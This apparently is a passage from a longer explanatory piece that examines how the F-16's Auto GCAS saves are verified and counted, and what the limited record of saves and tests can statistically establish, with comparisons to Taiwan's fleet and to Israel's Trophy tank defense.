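Guardrails has flown five test flights, while Auto GCAS has protected F-16s for 12 years. Supporters of Auto GCAS usually cite the number of saves. On December 2, 2026, Tal Galor of Lockheed Martin Israel said it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Each save is a claim that the aircraft would have crashed without the system, so its value as evidence depends on how investigators determine that.

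### How investigators confirm a save

According to Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, Major Luke O'Sullivan, the instructor in the Arizona incident, saw his student's jet pull out of its dive but couldn't tell whether Auto GCAS or the student was flying it. He found out after the mission from the recording of the student's head-up display.

The Air Force Safety Center reviews possible saves. Its spokesman Keith Wright said in 2020 that a review could take up to three months while investigators gathered data, according to Asia Times, which relayed a Military.com report. The center was then reviewing a July 2020 F-16 recovery over Nevada, which it later credited to Auto GCAS.

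Not every automatic recovery counts as a save. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* gives the center's reasoning for the July case and for another from January 2020. In January, the pilot passed out at 15,800 feet and the software took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground. In July, the pilot passed out at 17,000 feet and the software took over at about 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped with it. The center still credited Auto GCAS because it concluded that their own actions would have come too late.

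Recordings show when the software took over and what the pilot did next. They can't show when the pilot would have acted without the software, so investigators have to estimate it. The estimate is fairly reliable when the pilot is unconscious. Amy Burns told Air & Space Forces Magazine that her team designed Auto GCAS to take over with only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left to act. A pilot still unconscious then would have to wake up, understand the situation and start pulling up in that time.

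An awake pilot is a harder case, and the first save involved one. In November 2014, Auto GCAS pulled an F-16 out of a steep dive while its pilot was firing at a target on the ground. According to the magazine, he then added to the pull himself, reached 7 g and bottomed out at 1,680 feet, roughly 1,300 feet higher than the software alone would have managed. (The same article elsewhere puts the recovery at just over 500 feet, so one of the heights is wrong or measures something else.)

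Time available assumes a 5 g pull, and a pilot who pulls harder can start later. In the 45-degree dive at 250 m/s from the earlier examples, a 5 g pull-up takes 450 meters of altitude and a 7 g pull-up about 304, so the harder pull can start about 0.8 seconds later. A pilot in that dive who could pull 7 g at once would therefore have had 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to save himself after the software took over. The 2014 pilot had already waited longer than test pilots found comfortable, so he would probably have crashed. But that depends on how much longer he would have concentrated on his target, which a flight recorder cannot measure.

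The count could also be too low. Auto GCAS shows converging chevrons before it takes over, and a distracted pilot who notices them may pull up in time. The display would then have prevented a crash, but investigators would have no automatic recovery to review.

### Pilots who recover without the system

On December 8, 2025, the pilot of a Taiwanese F-16V without Auto GCAS passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000, NOWnews reports. His wingman called him repeatedly over the radio until he woke up, pulled out of the descent and flew home. Taiwan had ordered Auto GCAS for its F-16s but had not yet installed it.

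It isn't clear what Auto GCAS would have done, because that depends on the dive. Suppose the aircraft was over the sea and the pilot began to pull up at 6,000 feet. In a 45-degree dive at 250 m/s, a recovery needs 627 meters, or about 2,060 feet, so the software would not have acted yet. In a vertical dive at 300 m/s, the 5 g pull-up alone takes about 2,050 meters, or 6,700 feet, so the software would have taken over before the aircraft reached 6,000 feet. A pilot who pulled 7 g at 6,000 feet in that vertical dive would have needed about 4,600 feet and would have survived unaided.

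If the aircraft in that vertical dive had been equipped with Auto GCAS, it would have pulled up while the pilot was still unconscious. Investigators would then have had to estimate when he would have woken up, and they could easily have credited the system with saving him, even though he actually saved himself without it.

Most pilots who pass out in flight don't crash. The Safety Center told Popular Science about eight cases of G-LOC in fiscal year 2020, across fighters and training aircraft, none of which caused injuries or damage. Auto GCAS activated in only two of them. Some of the other pilots were in trainers, where an instructor could have taken over, and some may have had enough height to recover. If the Air Force had counted every G-LOC case as a death prevented, it would have reported eight saves that year instead of two.

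Taiwan's next accident shows the opposite danger, that of assuming Auto GCAS would have prevented a crash. On January 6, 2026, Captain Hsin Po-yi's F-16V crashed into the sea on a training flight. Politicians pressed the air force to install the system faster, and a former test pilot told NOWnews that it might have prevented several of Taiwan's earlier crashes. But Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that the air force has said a computer failure could have caused this one. If the mission computer had failed, Auto GCAS would have lost its data too. In May 2026 the American manufacturer was still decoding the flight recorder, which searchers had recovered in March.

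Taiwan also wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff to ask for faster progress. 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that the United States released new flight control software for joint testing in July 2026 and began delivering the installation kits in batches. Taiwan's defense ministry expects to finish by the end of 2028, two years later than planned.

### Why the published counts differ

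Published counts of lives saved range from two to thirteen, mostly because they come from different years. The early figures come from Air & Space Forces Magazine and Shapiro. The figure for July 2019 comes from *Air Force F-35s Are Getting Ground Collision Avoidance Tech 7 Years Early* (2019), and those for 2020 come from Asia Times and Wetsig. Two later counts are undated. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the lower one, and Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* gives the higher.

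| Date | Aircraft | People |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | 2 | 2 |
| May 2016 | 4 | 4 |
| July 2019 | Not stated | 8 |
| After the January 2020 save | 9 | 10 |
| After the July 2020 save | 10 | 11 |
| Undated, AFRL | 11 | 12 |
| Undated, Lockheed Martin | 12 | 13 |

The later counts have one more person than aircraft because one of the saved aircraft was a two-seater with two people aboard. Slides by Hook and Skoog give nine lives saved, which fits between the counts for July 2019 and January 2020.

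Auto GCAS made ten saves in its first 5.9 years. If Galor's count is complete, it has made only two in the 6.3 years since, which is surprising because the Air Force planned to add it to hundreds more F-16s from 2022. If the underlying rate had stayed constant, the probability that two or fewer of the 12 saves would fall in the later period would be only about 1.4 percent.

An outdated count is a more likely explanation than a real decline in close calls. Lockheed Martin gives the same totals as Galor on a page that still refers to June 2019 as a future date. Somebody updated the count after July 2020 without updating the rest of the page, and Galor may have taken her figures from the same source. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes work to expand and upgrade the system but gives no newer total. The safest reading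 is therefore "at least 12 aircraft."

Shapiro reports that the Air Force expected Auto GCAS to save 10 lives and upward of 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life. The count of saved pilots passed 10 within six years, while the count of saved aircraft is still below 14. One reason is that pilots are counted differently in the forecast and the save counts. Edwards Air Force Base records 34 F-16 crashes of this kind between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths, or about 0.7 deaths per crash. The forecast has the same ratio of lives to aircraft, presumably because some pilots eject in time. The save counts include everybody aboard, on the assumption that they all would have died.

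At the historical ratio of deaths to crashes, 12 crashes would have killed eight or nine people rather than 13. The true number is probably higher, because many of the saved pilots were unconscious and could not have ejected. Still, the count of aircraft saved is more reliable than the count of lives saved.

### Where the 98 percent comes from

The Air Force Research Laboratory claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths caused by flying into the ground, and this figure often appears next to the saves. Hobbs and colleagues report that test pilots trusted the system because it was 98 percent reliable. These are different claims, so the two figures aren't interchangeable.

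Suppose that 100 aircraft are about to hit the ground. If Auto GCAS is switched on and able to act in 98 of them, and works every time, it prevents 98 percent of the crashes with perfect reliability. If it is able to act in all 100 but fails twice, it prevents the same 98 percent with a reliability of 98 percent. If it can act in only 80 and fails in none, it is perfectly reliable but prevents only 80 percent. In general,

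$$\text{share prevented}=\text{share in which it can act}\times\text{reliability when it acts}.$$

The 98 percent figure began as a forecast made before the saves, so they can't be its source. Before the Air Force had fitted Auto GCAS to its F-16 fleet, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that officials hoped to cut the risk of ground collisions by 98 percent. The magazine put the losses since 1979 at 87 aircraft and 69 lives.

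The 98 percent figure can't be the success rate of the test recoveries either. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic fly-ups on 103 test flights with no failures, and a 2 percent failure rate would have produced about 33. The figure most plausibly comes from a review of past crashes to see which ones Auto GCAS could have prevented. Two percent of 87 crashes is about two, and Griffin and colleagues found the system effective against all past F-16 crashes with the landing gear up. That origin is a guess, but it would explain why the figure is so high and why it existed before the first save.

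Twelve saves can't confirm that Auto GCAS prevents 98 percent of crashes. If it does, there should be an average of 0.24 misses for every 12 saves, so a complete record would probably contain none. But a system that prevents 90 percent would average 1.3 misses for every 12 saves, and would still have none about a quarter of the time.

### What twelve saves can establish

Twelve is a small number, so chance has a large effect on it. If potential crashes happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number of saves follows a Poisson distribution. With an expected number of λ, the probability of exactly k saves is

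$$P(k)=\frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}.$$

If the same fleet could repeat the same years of flying, a reasonable guess for the average number of saves would be anywhere from about 6 to 21, the usual 95 percent interval for a count of 12. An average of 6.2 would produce 12 or more saves only 2.5 percent of the time, and an average of 21 would produce 12 or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time. Errors in the investigations and saves missing from the count would widen the range.

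The interval concerns how often pilots need saving. It contains no information about how often Auto GCAS fails when they do. Suppose, generously, that the 12 saves were the only occasions on which an aircraft needed the system, so that it succeeded 12 times out of 12. If it fails with probability p on each occasion, the chance of 12 successes in a row is (1 − p)¹². The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value that brings this chance down to 5 percent:

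$$(1-p)^{12}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/12}\approx 0.22.$$

Even 12 successes without a miss would rule out only failure rates above about 22 percent. Adding one miss would raise that limit to about 32 percent. To show with the same confidence that Auto GCAS works at least 98 percent of the time, the Air Force would need 149 successes without a miss, which would take almost 90 years at the pace of the first six years.

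The test flights include many more recoveries, so the upper limit on the failure rate is much lower. The calculation used earlier for 1,600 recoveries, applied to 1,670 fly-ups without a failure, gives a limit of about 0.18 percent, or one in 560. Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 2,000 automatic recoveries for the 2010 program, which would lower the limit to 0.15 percent. The two totals probably count different parts of the same testing, and the difference has little effect on the limit.

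More importantly, the test teams chose the conditions. They averaged about 16 fly-ups per flight, with alert pilots at the controls and engineers watching the equipment. Many of the runs must have been similar, and repeating a run at nearly the same speed, angle and place adds little information. If the 1,670 fly-ups covered only 200 situations, and the outcome within each was always the same, the limit would be about 1.5 percent. The tests could also miss a failure that occurs only when a sensor is degrading or the map has an unnoticed error.

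Each save is more informative than another test run because it happened in conditions that nobody planned. The saves and tests are most useful together, because the tests indicate that the recovery maneuver probably does not fail often, and the saves show that the whole system can work in ordinary flying when a pilot is actually unconscious.

Flight experience can't establish how often the rarest kind of failure occurs. Civil aviation limits catastrophic faults to one in a billion flight hours, a figure Hobbs and colleagues cite. For Auto GCAS, such a fault would take the controls of a safe aircraft and destroy it. A fleet of 600 F-16s, each flying 300 hours a year, would accumulate 180,000 hours a year. To demonstrate the billion-hour standard through flight hours alone, the fleet would need about 3 billion hours without such a fault, which would take roughly 17,000 years. Engineers therefore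 have to rely on redundancy, integrity checks and analysis.

### The missing denominators

Bad statistics nearly kept Auto GCAS from reaching the fleet. After the system worked in tests in the early 1990s, the Air Force halted the program because of data on crashes caused by spatial disorientation. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the decision. He told Shapiro that the study he received "did not have denominators and was not usable". The study listed crashes without the flying hours needed to calculate rates.

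Mapes checked the accident reports and found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or could not react at all, not because of combat or mechanical faults. He also calculated that every dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save $65 worth of aircraft. His findings helped restart the program.

The published save counts have the same defect as the study Mapes rejected. They omit the hours flown by equipped aircraft, the number of automatic recoveries that pilots didn't need, and the number of equipped aircraft that crashed anyway. A list of saves excludes failures, so it would look the same whether Auto GCAS had worked 12 times out of 12 or 12 times out of 20.

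A crash of an equipped aircraft counts as a failure of Auto GCAS if the system was on and had good data. If the pilot had lowered the landing gear or switched the system off, it worked as designed but didn't protect anybody. The first kind of crash lowers the reliability figure, while both kinds lower the share of crashes prevented. Popular Science attributes the 2018 death of a pilot from the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's demonstration team, to G-LOC during training. How to classify that crash depends on whether his aircraft had Auto GCAS, whether the system was active and whether it had enough height to work.

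Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* mentions in passing that the test squadron also tests fixes for "issues that have been found in the field". A good program should find and fix faults, but a list of the faults found in service, showing how often each appeared, would be better evidence about reliability than another save.

Comparing crash rates could avoid most of these difficulties, because nobody has to judge what would have happened in a particular dive. The 34 crashes between 1992 and 2004 come to about 2.6 a year. At that rate the Air Force would have had about 15 between the first installation in 2014 and July 2020. Auto GCAS made ten saves in that time, while only part of the fleet carried it. The two numbers are close enough to suggest that most of the saves were real and not ordinary low flying that investigators had miscounted.

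Crash counts for equipped aircraft would be even more convincing. Suppose these aircraft had no crashes, when ten would have been expected at the old rate. If the risk hadn't changed, the chance of that result would be e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. A total of only one crash would also be very unlikely. If the same ten prevented crashes were counted as saves, they could rule out only failure rates above 26 percent.

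The Air Force had a comparison group, because from 2014 until at least 2022 more than 300 older F-16s flew without Auto GCAS alongside newer ones that had it. The groups weren't identical, since the Air National Guard and Air Force Reserve flew most of the older aircraft and may have flown different missions. Adjusting for flying hours and mission type would remove some of that difference. Kevin Price of AFRL told Wetsig that Auto GCAS had "essentially solved" ground collisions for the newer F-16s. He may well be right, but showing it would require comparing the two groups' ground collision rates.

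Taiwan will have a harder time showing that Auto GCAS prevents crashes. NOWnews lists three fatal F-16 crashes there from 2018 to 2022 that involved a mountain or G-LOC, which makes three in the eight years to the end of 2025. At that rate, Taiwan would have about a one-in-three chance of going three years without such a crash even if the system did nothing. It would need about eight years without one before luck became an unlikely explanation.

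### Saves on combat missions

At least one save seems to have happened in combat. Norris, in *Ground Collision Avoidance System ‘Saves’ First F-16 In Syria*, describes the first saved aircraft as "believed" to be on operations against the Islamic State, which fits the strafing attack of November 2014. In 2016 the commander of the test squadron told Thuloweit that the system had saved four pilots "in training and combat". The second save happened on a training flight over the Mediterranean.

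A combat save is good evidence that Auto GCAS can avoid interfering with a pilot during a real attack and still act in time. But the danger was the ground, and the map showed its position correctly. None of the 12 saves involved an enemy's attempt to defeat the system. The record therefore contains no trials of protection against armed opponents, and it is consistent with any failure rate against them from 0 to 100 percent.

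### Trophy, a record against people who shoot

Trophy, an Israeli system for protecting tanks, has the kind of record that Auto GCAS lacks. Its radars detect an incoming rocket or missile, and a launcher fires small projectiles to destroy it before it reaches the vehicle. Like Auto GCAS, Trophy acts without waiting for the crew, who would be too slow.

Interceptions are easier to confirm than saves, because a destroyed rocket leaves physical evidence and was certainly fired by someone. Investigators still have to decide whether it would have hit the tank and penetrated the armor. The total number of attacks is harder to obtain. An army that published its failed interceptions would show its enemies which attacks work, so outsiders mostly learn about the successes, from the army or the manufacturer.

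Attackers can also change their methods. A small drone, for example, can drop a bomb onto a tank's roof. Intercepting a bomb falling slowly from above is a different problem from intercepting a fast rocket, so the earlier rocket interceptions would be evidence about another kind of attack.

The effect on the overall success rate can be large even if the defense itself gets no worse. Suppose a defense stops a share r₁ of rockets and a share r₂ of dropped bombs, and that w is the proportion of attacks that use rockets. Its overall success rate is

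$$R=w\,r_1+(1-w)\,r_2.$$

In an invented example, a defense stops 95 percent of rockets and 20 percent of bombs. If the enemy goes from using only rockets to using bombs in half its attacks, the share of attacks stopped falls from 95 percent to 57.5 percent. If it uses only bombs, the share falls to 20 percent. The enemy chooses the mix of weapons, w, and has a strong incentive to shift it toward whichever weapon works better.

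A good record makes the enemy change weapons sooner. When rockets keep failing, the enemy stops firing them, so most of the recorded successes are against a weapon the enemy no longer prefers. Suppose a defense has stopped all 40 attacks it faced. Taken at face value, that rules out failure rates above about 7 percent. But if only the last five attacks used the enemy's current weapon, the record rules out only failure rates above 45 percent for that weapon.

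The same formula applies to Auto GCAS, with shallow and steep dives in place of rockets and bombs, but no one is choosing the mix of dives to make the system fail. Pilots still pass out and lose their bearings for the same reasons, so the proportions change slowly. A save from 2014 remains useful evidence in 2026 unless the aircraft or the software has changed in a way that matters.

Past interceptions also remain partly relevant, because many armed groups have large stocks of rockets and will keep using them. A defense is still useful if it forces an enemy to replace a cheap, long-range weapon with one that is slower or has to get closer, even though the defense's success rate may then fall. The record supports a claim about rockets, but not the broader claim that the tank is safe.

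### Evidence that could take the place of saves

Since past successes lose value, evidence about protection against an armed opponent has to come largely from opponents who are trying to win now. In a free-play test, an opposing team that knows how the system works chooses its own actions and succeeds by beating the system, whereas in a scripted test the engineers choose those actions. Combat autonomy trials have moved partway toward free play. The X-62A has flown against a human-piloted F-16, as El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI* recounts, but under range safety rules that both sides accepted.

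Results against an opposing team need different statistics from those of Auto GCAS. Suppose the team loses 19 times and then finds a tactic that wins. The defense's record is 19 successes out of 20, or 95 percent, but if the tactic works every time from then on, its future success rate against that team is zero. The useful measurements are how long the team took to find the tactic, how often it worked when repeated, and how long the engineers needed to counter it. Several teams that don't share ideas would provide more information than one team with several times as many flights.

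If the attackers lost all thirty trials of a free-play test, the result would rule out success rates above about 10 percent, but only for that team, with its equipment and the time it had. A national air force could spend years on the problem. Free-play tests are therefore better at exposing weaknesses than at proving their absence, although a defense that has survived several determined teams deserves more confidence than one tested only against scripted attacks.

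Reporting failures would make any record of saves more useful, whether the system protects against ground collisions or missiles. The Safety Center set a useful example when it reported all eight cases of G-LOC in 2020 instead of just the two saves. A military can't safely publish the details of every miss by a defensive system, but it could give outside evaluators with security clearances the full list of attacks, and publish the number of attacks, the number that got through and the period covered. Even totals published after a long delay would be better than a count of successes alone.

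The remaining remedy is to claim less, because showing that an aircraft can survive missile attack in general would require evidence about every missile and every tactic. A developer could more reasonably claim that an aircraft above a stated speed will outrun one named type of missile, provided the missile is fired from beyond a stated distance and the aircraft begins its escape within two seconds of launch. Engineers can test each part of that claim, and intelligence officers can identify developments that would make it false, such as a longer-burning motor. The claim should also be dated, because the evidence for it will become outdated as the enemy buys new missiles.
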